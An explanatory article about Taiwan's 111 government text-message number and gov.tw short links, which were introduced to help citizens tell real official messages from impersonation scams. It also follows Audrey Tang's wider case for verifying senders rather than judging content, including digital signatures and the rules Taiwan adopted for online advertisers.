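# Audrey Tang and Taiwan's 111 number: how citizens can tell real government messages from fakes

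## What problem were the 111 number and gov.tw links meant to solve?

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs introduced the 111 number and gov.tw links in response to fraudulent texts that posed as bills. Audrey Tang was the minister at the time. Government bodies share the number for texting the public, and they share a service that turns long web addresses into short links beginning with gov.tw. A person who receives a text about a fine or an unpaid bill can check the number and the start of any link to judge whether a government body sent it. Tang has made the two measures part of a wider argument about AI and imitation, but the scams that prompted them were simple enough to carry out without AI.

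The ministry opened on 27 August 2022, with Tang as its first head. It took over work on telecommunications, information security and the internet from several older bodies, including the transport ministry and the National Communications Commission (NCC), Taiwan's telecoms regulator. It also builds digital services for other agencies. The ministry therefore dealt with both the phone companies that carry texts and the agencies that send them, and a shared number needs both to cooperate.

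### A water bill for NT$395

Before the 111 number existed, most Taiwanese agencies texted the public from ten-digit numbers that looked like anyone's mobile number. Fraudsters could text in an agency's name from their own ten-digit numbers, and recipients had no official number to compare them with. For at least ten months, for example, fraudsters posed as Taiwan Water Corporation, the state-owned water supplier.

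An early version of the text told customers to reply "1" or open a link, or else lose their water, according to a warning from the water company that Taiwan Immigrants' Global News Network, a government news site, passed on. A company notice of 16 August 2023, quoted in a reply on the volunteer fact-checking site Cofacts, gives the deadline as midnight that day. By November the text read more like a bill. The copy that the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined in *【詐騙】簡訊搭配網址稱「台灣自來水公司」* (2023) demanded NT$275 by 22 November and included a payment link. Two later copies demand NT$395, about US$12, in identical wording except for the deadline and link. One has a deadline of 5 June and a link from the private shortening service Bitly. The other, Cofacts' *【台灣自來水公司】貴戶本期水費已逾期*, has a deadline of 14 June and a link from a rival service.

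On 28 June 2024, the police anti-fraud site 165全民防騙網 reported in *繳費簡訊真假分不清？* (2024) that such a link led to a phishing page, an almost perfect imitation website that collects personal or payment details. Customers entered their card details to pay the NT$395, and thieves then ran up NT$60,000 in charges. Fraudsters used the same method in the name of Taipower, the state electricity company. Both companies had been texting from 111 since January 2024, so the police could tell people to look for that number, which they could not have done a year earlier.

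Without a clear sign that a text was genuine, customers had to rely on what they knew of the company's habits and the details of its website. Taiwan Water told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that it texts only customers who have missed two bills in a row and use a lot of water, and that these texts never contain a link. The Center also found that the real website has customers enter their account number in three parts and shows them the address of the account before they pay. The fake page had a single box, accepted anything typed into it, and showed everyone the same bill.

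These tests are sound, but few people would run them over a US$12 bill, and they work for only one company. The advice was also inconsistent. The reply on Cofacts quoted another fact-checking site's statement that Taiwan Water never sends payment reminders by text, but the company had said that it sometimes does.

Some texts of this kind are real, so a cautious household that ignored them all could miss official notices. Early messages from the 111 number included notices of overdue tax, fines, pension rights and changes to clinic schedules, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The 111 Government SMS Platform Sent Out Over 4 Million Messages*. The ministry reports that some people learned of debts through a text from the justice ministry's enforcement agency and paid them, which it takes as a sign that they recognised and trusted the message. It gives no figure for this and no comparison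 with the response to earlier texts.

President Tsai Ing-wen said the government had intercepted 16.32 million fraudulent calls and more than 6.89 million fraudulent texts in the first nine months of 2023, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. Her figures cover fraud of every kind, so they do not show how many of the texts posed as government messages. They also count only texts that were stopped before reaching their intended victims.

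### What a text message shows about its sender

A text message comes with a label for its sender, which the phone displays at the top of the screen. The label may be a phone number or, in many countries, a name. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), Australia's telecoms regulator, calls such a name a "sender ID" in *About the register*. The phone shows the label without verifying it and groups the message with any earlier ones that carry the same label.

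This is harmless as long as someone along the route checks that the sender has a right to the label. Organisations usually send bulk texts from a computer system, and the label travels with the message as data. If nobody checks it, a fraudster can enter another organisation's name. The fake then appears in the same thread as genuine messages from, say, the post office, which makes it more believable. Since July 2026, Australia has addressed this with a register of sender names. Carriers must mark texts from unregistered names as "Unverified", according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

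Phone calls have a similar weakness. *Government rolls out tech to secure phone numbers, stop scam callers* (2023), from Taiwan's Executive Yuan (cabinet), describes work by the NCC and phone companies to block calls from abroad that displayed a Taiwanese number.

A label can therefore mislead because it is forged, as in the Australian example, or because it is accurate but means nothing to the reader. A fake water bill could exploit the second problem alone. In a June 2024 notice, the police told people to be wary of unfamiliar numbers and foreign prefixes such as +63 (the Philippines), but an unfamiliar number is weak evidence of fraud when real agencies also write from numbers that nobody recognises.

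One solution to this problem is a short code, a phone number of three to six digits that an approved sender uses for text messages. It is easy to spot among ten-digit numbers. People in Taiwan already knew several short codes, including 165, the police anti-fraud hotline, and 1922, the disease-control hotline. In May 2021, 1922 gained a second use that put it on phones across the country.

That month Taiwan tightened its COVID-19 rules, and shops and restaurants had to keep a record of visitors. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Tang, then a minister without portfolio, led the team that added texting to the 1922 hotline. When a visitor scanned a printed code at the door, the phone prepared a text to 1922 containing a random number for the venue, and the visitor pressed "send". According to *1922 SMS*, an account by PDIS, Tang's office at the time, the five major phone companies helped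 develop the system, stored the texts themselves and had to delete them after 28 days. The scheme made a short official number part of daily life and gave Tang's team experience building a text service with the phone companies. It didn't help people identify official messages, because the public was texting the government.

The ministry chose one number for all agencies. Separate short codes would have given the public a long list to remember. Tang explained the choice by pointing to the many fake texts about water and utility bills. In another conversation, Tang gave a looser rule, that an official number "always begins with 1" and is always short. That rule is useful because it also covers services such as 165 and 1922, which kept their existing short codes during the trial, as Taiwan Immigrants' Global News Network reported. President Tsai's advice at the launch, to be careful with any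 supposed government text from a number other than 111, was simpler to remember but slightly too strict.

Both the ministry and Tang also said in 2023 that nobody could imitate the new number. Fraudsters later did.

### Links that hide where they lead

The 111 number identifies the sender of a text, but the theft usually happens on a website. A link shortener replaces a long web address with a short one that forwards anyone who opens it to the original page. Short links suit text messages and printed notices, but they hide the destination because the visible part shows only the shortening company's name.

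Taiwanese agencies had been using private link shorteners for their own announcements. Chen Chen-Yu, chief engineer at the government's Soil and Water Conservation Bureau, complained on social media that such links on official papers and messages were "weird" and risky, and suggested a shortener that only the government could use. Tang liked the idea and told ministry staff to start on it at once. The Ministry of Digital Affairs gave two reasons for the service in *Taiwan’s moda Begins Offering an Official URL-shortening Service to the Public*. Private short links came in many forms and under many names, so people could not tell which led to government websites. Fraudsters could also use the same services to hide illegal sites or pose as the government.

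The fake water bills support this. Someone who had seen private short links on official notices would have had no reason to be suspicious of a Bitly link in a text. A link that begins with gov.tw is different because Taiwan reserves that domain for its government.

### Provenance, authentication and truth

An official number gives a message provenance, or reliable information about where it came from. A customer who looks for 111 before paying a bill is doing a simple form of authentication, which means checking that a sender is who they claim to be.

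Neither the 111 number nor a gov.tw link establishes that a message is true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes source from truth for images, sound, video and text. In its *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), provenance covers the source of a piece of content and the history of changes to it. NIST warns that authentic content can still mislead, and that a technical mark of authenticity can create false trust, for instance when somebody takes a genuine item out of context.

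The water bill shows that knowing who sent a message is different from knowing whether it is accurate. A real text from Taiwan Water could state the wrong sum because of a billing error. A fake one could state the exact sum a customer owes, by luck or through stolen data, and the money would still go to a thief. Someone who receives a demand for payment mostly needs to know who will get their card details, and they can learn that from the message's origin. Knowing the origin helps much less when a ministry makes a claim about, say, the safety of a medicine. The number 111 would show that the claim is official, but readers would still have to decide whether to believe it.

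### From the first links to a government-wide contract

The gov.tw links came before the 111 number. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *本部各單位業務報告書面資料* (2022), an internal report from late September, staff planned a simple version for 1 October 2022 and the complete service for the end of January 2023. By mid-October the ministry was testing the links with a few departments. From 14 to 20 October, agencies registered about 100 links and the ministry counted some 170,000 uses, most of which must have been people opening the links. Much of the early traffic probably came from short links that the epidemic command centre sent to the public through a disease-control app.

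Tang announced the 111 number on 25 August 2023, after the cabinet approved it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) said the purpose was to reduce scams that impersonate the government, and presented the number and the gov.tw links as two parts of one effort. The ministry finished the 111 platform, which agencies use to send these texts, at the end of September and began a trial. President Tsai launched the service on 24 October by texting the reporters in the room from 111. The first users included the health, labour and economic affairs ministries, the national research academy and the city government of Tainan.

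Tang said in FTV News' *Government launches ‘111’ text messaging platform* (2023) that the first phase cost NT$12 million, about US$370,000, to build. That excludes the ongoing cost of the messages, which the sending agencies pay for.

Use was modest during the trial, with 80,111 messages sent by 9 November, according to the Taipei Times (2023). On 4 January 2024 a joint purchasing contract opened the service to agencies and state-owned companies throughout Taiwan, so they didn't each need a separate procurement. By the end of that month 24 agencies had sent more than 4.32 million texts, and users included Taiwan Water and Taipower. Tang left office on 20 May 2024, when a new president took over, and Huang Yen-nun became minister.

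## How do gov.tw links and the 111 number identify the government?

The ministry controls who can send a text from 111 or create a link that starts with https://gov.tw/, whereas anyone can write a text that mentions the government. Tang called the result a "shared presence". The public sees gov.tw and a few letters, however long the original web address is, which makes official messages easy to recognise and harder to imitate. The reliability of the number and the links depends on how well the ministry and the phone companies keep outsiders from using them, and on how consistently agencies use them.

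### Creating a short link

Chen Chen-Yu's complaint about private link shorteners led to a link shortener for government employees. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, an employee enters the long address of a web page and verifies an official email address. The service then returns a link of the form https://gov.tw/xxx, in which three letters stand for the page. Tang's slides for reporters in December 2022 specify that the email address must be a gov.tw one, to keep impostors out.

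The email check is useful because the ministry also runs the network behind those addresses, the Government Service Network. Under the ministry's rules, the network serves the presidential office, the branches of central government, local governments and councils, and other bodies the ministry approves. Its domains are gov.tw and a Chinese-language equivalent. A fraudster would therefore need access to an official's mailbox to make a gov.tw short link, whereas almost anyone can make a link with a private service such as Bitly.

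One check on an employee can cover many readers. In the test week of October 2022, people used each link about 1,700 times on average.

The service also has a reverse lookup, where anyone can enter the three letters and see the original address before opening the link. This makes up for the main weakness of short links, which is that they hide the destination. In November 2025 the National Institute of Cyber Security urged people not to click on shortened links, the Taipei Times reported. Popular shorteners, including Bitly and TinyURL, made up more than half of the ten largest sources of phishing indicators worldwide in the first nine months of that year. Anyone who followed the institute's advice literally would also avoid gov.tw short links. A cautious person can check them with the lookup, but most people probably won't use it for a routine notice.

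### How to read the address

In March 2024 the ministry sent a text from 111 inviting people to register for an online citizens' assembly on AI and reliable information. The text contained the link https://gov.tw/XYk. On Cofacts, a volunteer called ETT judged the message very probably genuine and explained that readers should check how the part of the link between "https://" and the next slash ends. In this link that whole part is gov.tw, and the letters after the slash only identify a page.

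An address can resemble a gov.tw address without belonging to the government. Another Cofacts volunteer, Apphia Chang, passed on two lookalikes from a New Taipei police page: "abcgov.tw", and "g0v.tw" with a zero in place of the letter o. The address g0v.tw belongs to a well-known civic technology community, not the government. Dots separate the levels of a web address, and whoever holds a name controls every level to its left. The government therefore controls 500.gov.tw, which Chang judged genuine. But abcgov.tw has no dot before "gov", so it is a separate name, unrelated to gov.tw.

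An address that begins with gov.tw can still be fake. In the invented address https://gov.tw.water-bill.example/XYk, the part before the first single slash ends in water-bill.example, so whoever holds that name controls the page. For a short link, the safe rule is that a slash must come right after gov.tw.

A genuine gov.tw link can lead to a private website. When the ministry announced the service, it said that any link beginning with https://gov.tw/ was governmental and safe to open. But the link in the assembly invitation led to a form on SurveyCake, a private survey service. Nothing suggests that the form was harmful, and the organisers had chosen it themselves. A government body had issued the link, as the address indicated, but the people who registered entered their details on a private company's website.

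On Go.USA.gov, a similar American service that has since closed, only government employees could create links, and the links could lead only to government addresses, apart from exceptions the service approved (*Go.USA.gov Creates Short, Trustworthy .gov URLs*, 2014). Users could therefore infer something about the destination as well as the sender. Taiwan's looser practice lets agencies use commercial tools, but people should check the address again once the page opens, especially before they enter personal details.

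### From the agency to the phone

More parties handle a 111 text than a short link. Before Taiwan Water can text a customer about an unpaid bill, for example, it must have the Ministry of Digital Affairs' authorisation to use the 111 platform. An applicant assesses whether the platform suits its purpose, budgets for the messages and any changes to its own computer systems, submits a form and names a contact person. This procedure is in the ministry's current management rules for the platform, *政府 111專屬短碼簡訊平臺管理及使用說明*. The rules are undated, but they mention the three-part check that the ministry introduced in June 2025, so they must date from then or later.

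Once the company has an account, its staff can send texts by typing a message on a web page or uploading a file for a large batch. The company can also connect its billing system to the platform so that reminders go out automatically.

The platform accepts connections only from a list of permitted internet addresses, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2025 announcement, *111 Government-Exclusive Shortcode Messages Further Upgraded*. Someone with a stolen password would also need to connect from a permitted address. The ministry also says it encrypts data throughout the transfer, which should stop outsiders from reading or changing messages.

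These controls protect the platform, but a fraudster could try to bypass it by entering 111 as the sender in another bulk-texting system. Only the phone companies can stop that, because the customer's phone displays whatever sender label it receives. When Tang announced the number in August 2023, the Ministry of Digital Affairs said it had arranged for the companies to check texts at the sending end, so that only the platform could send texts as 111, whether they started in Taiwan or abroad.

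The ministry relied on these controls when it promised that nobody could impersonate the number. That promise was too broad, because phone companies can block only messages that pass through their networks. Fraudsters later sent texts marked 111 from fake base stations, illegal radio equipment that imitates a phone company's mast and sends messages directly to nearby phones.

A thief could also get round the block by taking over an agency's account and connecting from a permitted address. The false text would really come from 111, so the phone companies would have no reason to stop it. To deal with this risk, the ministry's rules require agencies to review their accounts regularly and close those of staff who leave. An agency that connects its own system must also control access to it, keep logs and watch for unusual activity. If an agency discovers a stolen account, a leaked key, an altered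 message or an abnormal burst of texts, it must act at once and tell the ministry, which can have the connection suspended until the agency has fixed the problem. Agencies that hire a contractor to send their texts must write confidentiality and incident reporting into the contract.

The ministry's rules also allow public schools, state-owned companies and certain other organisations to which the Government Procurement Act applies to use 111, although the National Immigration Agency told its readers that only government entities could. A text from 111 is therefore official in the sense that the ministry has admitted its sender to the platform, but the sender may be a school or a water company.

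### What agencies may send

The management rules limit what an approved sender can put in a text, and they are strictest about links. An agency may include a link only if it needs the link for its work and the link uses gov.tw or another government domain. The agency must confirm that the link is necessary, correct and trustworthy, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs can demand an explanation. In February 2024, the ministry had said only that texts with links would give priority to gov.tw.

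A text from November 2023 shows why a firmer rule was useful. Academia Sinica, the national research academy, used 111 to offer people a NT$50 convenience-store voucher for completing a five-minute survey on happiness. The long link used the academy's own sinica.edu.tw domain and ended in random characters. Scams also often offer small rewards and use unreadable links, so the 111 number was the only part of the text that would have reassured a stranger. Someone submitted a screenshot to Cofacts, where a volunteer called Rosalind marked it as genuine because it came from 111.

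Under the current rules the academy would probably have to use a different link, because edu.tw is the domain for educational institutions. It could create a gov.tw short link that forwards to the same survey. Recipients would see a familiar address before they clicked, but the destination would be the same, and its safety would still depend on the agency's own checks.

Agencies may not ask people to reply to 111 messages, because the platform cannot receive texts. People can therefore recognize a text that asks for a reply as fake, even if a fraudster has made it show 111 as the sender. The early fake water notice that told customers to reply "1" would fail this test.

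An agency may not rely on a 111 text alone to verify a payment or transfer. The ministry had listed payment verification codes among the things people might receive from 111, but the person who enters a code may be a fraudster who talked the customer into reading it out. Agencies can still send ordinary reminders about bills.

Agencies must also keep private and sensitive information out of their texts. If the law or their work requires them to include some, they must mask it, remove identifying details or keep it to a minimum. This protects people whose messages someone else might read. But a reminder without an account number or a full name gives the customer less to compare with their own records, and a fraudster can copy it more easily, so the text needs other identifying details. By February 2024 the ministry required each message to name the agency or service, and the three-part check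 later added the last three digits of the recipient's phone number.

A gov.tw link or the 111 number doesn't guarantee that a message is accurate. Staff who type messages or upload files must check for errors, wrong recipients and duplicates before sending, and the ministry leaves each agency to set up its own procedure.

### What happens to the records

The ministry said in its 2025 announcement that the platform does not keep recipients' information after it sends a text. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's management rules, under which agencies can look up three months of sending records on the platform and download copies every month for audits and archives.

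The two statements could both be true if the records left out phone numbers or showed only part of them. But the rules also require agencies to look after the "recipient data" and delivery results they obtain from the platform, which suggests the platform holds at least some information about recipients for a time. The ministry may have meant that it keeps nothing permanently, or it may have changed its practice between the two documents. Neither document lists what a sending record contains.

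An agency's downloaded copies can last longer than three months, regardless of what the platform deletes. So someone who wants to know who holds a record of their overdue tax notice would have to ask both the ministry and the agency that sent it.

### Two inferences from one number

People can use the number to conclude that a text from 111 is official, or that a text claiming to be official but sent from a different number is fake. The first conclusion holds only if outsiders can't send from 111, and phone companies can block them. The second holds only if government bodies never text from any other number, and phone companies can't make an agency use the 111 platform.

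Tang said that if a text claims to be from Taiwan Water or Taipower and doesn't come from 111, "then that is fake". The claim is well founded for those two companies. Both have texted only from 111 since January 2024, and their payment reminders never contain short links, according to 165全民防騙網.

The claim is weaker for the government as a whole. According to the Taipei Times, President Tsai's advice at the launch to be careful with other numbers applied only once the rollout was complete. All agencies were due to use 111 from the start of 2024. But under the later management rules, each agency is still supposed to assess whether the platform meets its needs before ordering, which implies that some may decide it doesn't. For instance, a clinic that wants patients to confirm appointments by text could not collect their replies through 111.

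Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 texts claiming to be official are real and 40 are fake, and that none of the fakes displays 111. If agencies send 90% of the real texts from 111, then 54 come from that number and 6 come from others. Of the 46 texts from other numbers, 40 are fake, or about 87%, so recipients would be right to be very suspicious of them.

Now suppose that agencies send only half of the real texts from 111. The other 30 real texts and the 40 fakes come from other numbers, so 57% of those 70 texts are fake. A text from another number is still more suspect than average, since only 40% of all the texts are fake. But a person who deleted everything that didn't come from 111 would lose 30 real notices.

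The result also depends on how common fakes are. If 90 of the 100 texts were real and 10 were fake, and agencies again sent 90% of the real ones from 111, then 9 real texts and 10 fakes would come from other numbers. Only 53% of the texts from other numbers would be fake. A text from another number is certain to be fake only if every real text comes from 111.

People who followed Tang's looser rule and trusted short numbers that begin with 1 would accept genuine texts from the older official hotlines. They would also accept texts from some private senders, because Chunghwa Telecom has given businesses six-digit codes that begin with 123.

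Someone who gets a supposed official text from a number other than 111 can treat it as unconfirmed and contact the agency using contact details that didn't come from the text. To check a water or electricity bill, the police advise customers to call the local office at the number printed on an earlier bill, or to call the company's hotline, which is 1910 for Taiwan Water and 1911 for Taipower.

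## Why does Tang want people to check the sender instead of spotting the fake?

Tang thinks that when people get a message from a stranger, they should usually check the sender instead of judging whether the message looks real, because AI has made appearance a poor guide. For example, a customer who gets a text that appears to be from the water company can call the number on an old bill. Tang made this argument to the New York Times and Bloomberg in late 2023, around the launch of the 111 number, and developed it in March 2024 with a group of Stanford University researchers and students. Tang first applied the idea to government texts but soon extended it to advertisers on Facebook and YouTube, and a version of that proposal became law.

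### Cheap imitation

Tang starts from the falling cost of scams. In the ministry's transcript *Interview with New York Times*, Tang said that elaborate scams used to be expensive because they needed someone who knew the local culture. Now one expert can train a model to do the job perhaps 80% as well for almost nothing, and a fraudster can hold 10,000 conversations at once. The 80% is a rough impression. In another ministry transcript, *Conversation with Bloomberg*, Tang added that the fraudster need not speak Mandarin. Language models also tend to make things up, which deters businesses from using them but doesn't hinder scammers.

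Steven Lee Myers, a New York Times reporter, asked whether anyone had seen AI used deceptively on a large scale. Tang pointed to scam calls with cloned voices but gave no figures. The fake water bills are weak evidence for Tang's argument, since fraudsters reused the same wording for months. Tang's point about cost is still a reason to expect more varied scams and to use checks like the 111 number elsewhere.

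Tang argues that content no longer shows whether a person is behind it. According to a transcript on archive.tw, which publishes Tang's conversations, Tang told the Stanford group that the "epistemic backstop", the last resort for deciding what is real, had gone. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people rated falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than those written by humans. Tang co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support.

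Tang also told the Stanford group that deepfakes had almost no effect on Taiwan's January 2024 election because people recognised them as fakes. This is compatible with Tang's advice to check the sender if viewers relied on something other than the image, such as warnings that fakes were circulating. Tang, then a minister, had given one such warning about two years earlier by releasing a deepfake of Tang's own face. But general wariness is little help in judging a text about a plausible US$12 bill.

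Tang's last reason is that tracing and correcting fakes comes too late. In September 2023, in the ministry's *Interview with National Review*, Tang compared the new kind of manipulation to a mailing list that sends every subscriber a different letter. Fact-checkers never see most of the letters, and some contain only accurate news with a slanted comment, so there is no false claim to correct. In the water bill case, many households received the same text, so one answer on Cofacts could help them all. If each household had received a different text, an answer would have helped only one of them.

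### Why Tang works at the level of the actor

Tang uses a framework that divides a manipulation campaign into actor, behaviour, content and distribution. With a fake water bill, the actor is the fraudster, and the behaviour is posing as the water company and texting thousands of people. The content is the demand for NT$395, and the distribution is how the text spreads. Fact-checkers work on content, and people who trace rumours work on distribution. Tang wanted the ministry to work on actors and behaviour, before a message reaches anyone. The 111 number works at the actor level because it restricts who can send from it, whatever the text contains.

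Checking the sender is partly a practical choice, because a fraudster can reword a text in seconds but can't get permission to use the 111 platform. It is also a political choice. In the ministry's *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, Tang said that judging content is not a minister's business and should be left to journalists and fact-checkers, and argued that a government alienates more and more people when it does the debunking.

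Checking the sender instead of the content keeps officials from ruling on what is true, but it gives them a say in who counts as verified. That is uncontroversial for 111, where the government vouches for its own agencies and companies. It matters more once private citizens need a government-approved credential to be believed.

A verified sender can also mislead people, just as NIST warned that authentic content can. Tang told Bloomberg that over-reliance on persuasive AI, and addiction to it, were slightly more worrying than deepfakes. Tang gave the example of a charming virtual version of a candidate that chats with voters all day. A campaign could run such a chatbot openly under its own name, and a voter who checked the sender would find nothing wrong.

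### Presuming that a stranger is a bot

Tang calls the proposed change flipping the default. People used to assume that a message came from a human unless it showed signs of automation. Under Tang's rule, you would treat someone as human if you have met them, or if they are in your address book and share contacts with you. You would presume everyone else is a bot until they authenticate themselves, for example with a digital signature.

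The word "bot" blurs two questions, whether a human is writing and whether the sender is who they claim to be. Taiwan Water's real reminders can go out automatically from its billing system, while a human may have typed the fake ones. Tang told the New York Times that an AI model on Tang's laptop drafts emails in Tang's style, and that Tang reads them before sending. Those emails are mostly machine-written, but the recipient can still hold Tang responsible for them. For someone deciding whether to pay a bill, who sent the message matters much more than whether a machine wrote it.

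The presumption is also hard on honest strangers. An agency can join the 111 platform once and reassure millions of people, but a nurse calling from an unfamiliar line or a parent organising a class trip would have to prove their identity each time. Tang's answer is that public infrastructure would give everyone free digital signatures. That would lower the burden, but both sides would still need the tools and the knowledge to use them. The presumption is easier to defend when a stranger asks for money or a password, because a mistake can do serious harm and a genuine caller can usually wait.

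A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody changes the document or moves the signature to another document. A certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a particular person. In Taiwan, the authority must be the government or an organisation it approves. Tang contrasted digital signatures with a photo of an identity card, which a thief can steal from one company and use to open an account at another.

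### Proof without a name

If people must sign their messages to be believed, those with good reasons to stay anonymous won't be believed. Tang told the Stanford group that this was the main worry, and mentioned whistleblowers. The proposed remedy was a digital wallet, an app that stores official credentials, combined with zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

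A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

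A wallet app can use mathematics to do something similar with a credential. The government signs a credential containing, say, a name and date of birth, and the person keeps it on their phone. When a website needs to check whether a visitor is an adult, the app proves that it holds a valid credential with an early enough date of birth, without revealing the date or the name. The app can also compute a code for each person that stays the same on one website but differs on every other, so the website can refuse a second account from the same person without identifying them.

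In March 2024 Tang said that a working demonstration could already link a citizen's official certificate to an account on Ethereum, a blockchain, without notifying the state each time the person used it. Tang had built the demonstration in spare time with help from Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder.

The government's wallet has developed slowly and for more ordinary purposes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told the legislature in April 2026 that it had opened a test version to companies and the public on 31 March 2025. A trial for collecting parcels at convenience stores followed in December, and people had downloaded the app more than 90,000 times, in a country of about 23 million. The ministry planned to link the wallet to credentials such as driving licences and to write rules for governing it. It did not mention zero-knowledge proofs or anonymous speech in its account of the wallet.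 The ministry issued more than 400 credentials at a summit of the g0v civic technology community on 24 May 2026, according to its minutes.

Even a finished wallet would solve only part of the whistleblower's problem. It could prove anonymously that the writer is a real person, but readers of a leak mostly want to know whether the writer works where they claim to. The wallet could prove that only if the employer had issued a suitable credential.

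### From agencies to advertisers

Tang next turned to online advertising. Facebook had agreed in 2019 to check the identity of political advertisers in Taiwan. In the spring of 2024, Tang wanted to extend such checks to every advertiser because fraudsters were using ads with fake celebrities to draw people into private chats. Tang explained in the ministry's *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute* that an advertiser without a digital signature would be presumed to be a bot.

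Tang's example was Xie Jinhe, a well-known financial commentator whose likeness kept appearing in ads on YouTube. The advertisers' names often differed from Xie's by one character or sounded the same. Tang suspected the advertisers had used forged electronic signatures in other countries. If advertisers had to sign with a certificate that Taiwan recognised, nobody else could advertise as Xie.

Signatures would also make it harder for one person to pose as thousands. Schroeder and colleagues warn of "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together and imitate human social behaviour. A platform cannot easily tell 10,000 fake supporters from 10,000 real ones by reading their posts. If each account needed a certificate in a real person's name, anyone running 10,000 fake accounts would have to find 10,000 people or steal their credentials.

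The Stanford group raised the problem that China could pay a marketing firm, which could pay a gardening influencer to promote a political message. If the influencer then paid Facebook to show the post to more people, the signature would identify the influencer but not China. Tang replied that investigators would at least have a real name to start from, and could use other laws, such as the Anti-Infiltration Act, to trace the source of the money. That is a reasonable answer for the police, but someone who sees the post that evening still wouldn't know who funded it.

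Tang's proposal would not apply if the influencer didn't pay to promote the post. Tang was inclined to treat posts with no money behind them as free speech, even if they repeated Beijing's views. The proposal also left out Wikipedia and PTT, a popular Taiwanese discussion board, because neither sells extra visibility. These limits protect ordinary speech, but they mean the proposal would do little about swarms of unpaid posts.

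### A citizens' assembly and two laws

For the citizens' assembly of March 2024, the ministry texted invitations to random phone numbers. Tang said it sent 200,000 texts and chose 447 volunteers to represent the population by gender, occupation and home area. Days after the event, Tang gave the Stanford group a slightly different account: 170,000 texts, about 600 people selected, around 500 who turned up and 450 who stayed to the end. The difference matters because a group can become less representative as people drop out.

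Participants met in online rooms of about ten. Tang said an idea could advance only if its author persuaded the others in the room. After five hours of discussion, a language model combined the results into a package. According to Tang, more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and the rest could live with it.

The government had planned the rules on signatures before the assembly met, so Tang's statement that the participants "crowdsourced the laws" gives them too much credit for those rules. Tang had already described the plan for advertisers to the Global Taiwan Institute, and the amendment on digital signatures was already in the legislature four days after the assembly. The assembly gave the government evidence that the public supported the plan. Participants may have had more influence on other measures. Tang credits them with the idea of slowing down traffic to platforms that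 break the rules, which the final law allows in serious cases.

The legislature amended the Electronic Signatures Act in May 2024. Under the draft Tang had described, a digital signature would be treated like a personal seal, and anyone who denied signing would have to show, for instance, that a thief had used their card. This would make signatures more useful as evidence but put the burden of proof on people whose credentials are stolen.

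The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act followed in July. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the Taiwanese law firm Winkler Partners, explains the act's rules for advertising. Since 1 January 2025, Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok have had to verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad, and generally show both names. Ads that use AI to imitate a person must carry a label. Once the authorities report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove it or block access. A platform that breaches these duties can be liable, together with the advertiser, for victims' losses. Tang had long favoured this kind of liability because it makes the company that earns money from a harmful ad share the cost.

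The rule on who pays for ads goes further than the influencer's signature that Tang discussed at Stanford. But an opinion article in the Taipei Times warned in February 2025 that scammers could still buy ads through overseas and shell companies. The platform would then verify a real company, but the public would not learn who controls it.

The law is weaker on signatures than Tang's plan. Tang had told the Stanford group that they would be mandatory, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs' verification rules list a digital signature as one of eight ways to check an advertiser remotely. Others include a copy of an identity document, a one-time password, a match with a bank account, and a video call in which the advertiser holds up the document. A one-time password shows only that someone controls a phone or an account. Tang had warned that fraudsters could defeat video checks, although the rules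 require safeguards such as random questions and protection against masks and simulated images. The legislature left the articles on advertising platforms unchanged when it amended the act in January 2026.

### Have the fake ads disappeared?

In 2025 Tang said that people scrolling through Facebook or YouTube in Taiwan no longer saw deepfake ads, and that the government had fined Facebook nearly NT$20 million. In May 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta, Facebook's owner, NT$1 million over two ads that didn't disclose who was behind them, the Taipei Times reported. (The ministry's English statement, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, gives the fine as NT$100,000, but this would be below the legal minimum.) The ministry fined Meta another NT$15 million for 23 similar cases at the end of June, and NT$2.5 million in August. The three fines total NT$18.5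 million, which is close to Tang's figure.

The same cases cast doubt on the claim that the ads had disappeared. The August fine was for 1,763 violations that the Taipei city government reported between 18 June and 14 July. According to TVBS News, Meta had removed 77 ads too late, and the other 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser. So in about 96% of these cases, Facebook had broken the rule that ads must show who is behind them.

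According to Taiwan News, police said Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of 2025, and they complained of an "endless loop" in which Meta acted only after police reported a problem. In September 2026, the ministry published larger figures from the companies in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 380,000 a month. TikTok had removed 45,063 in the six months to March 2026 after reports from the authorities.

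These figures cover scam ads of all kinds. Meta may have removed many of the ads in its count before anyone saw them, so a high number can reflect better filtering as well as more fraud. TikTok's figure is more informative because TikTok removed those ads only after the authorities reported them.

In 2026 Tang gave a more specific figure, saying that deepfake investment scams had fallen by more than 94% during 2025 "according to official sources", and called the problem "all but solved". Tang did not name the sources or explain whether the figure counted ads, victims or money lost. That fall is compatible with the companies' totals, since deepfakes are only one kind of scam ad. It would be a major success, but about six scams would remain for every hundred there had been before.

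The ministry still wants platforms to detect fakes. Its 2026 priorities for them include AI that recognises the wording and promotional material of known scams, and stricter identity checks on high-risk accounts. Tang's argument against judging content applies most strongly to a person who has only one convincing message to go on. A platform has more evidence, because it can compare an ad with millions of others and with every scam the police have reported.

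## Was 111 copied, and has impersonation fallen?

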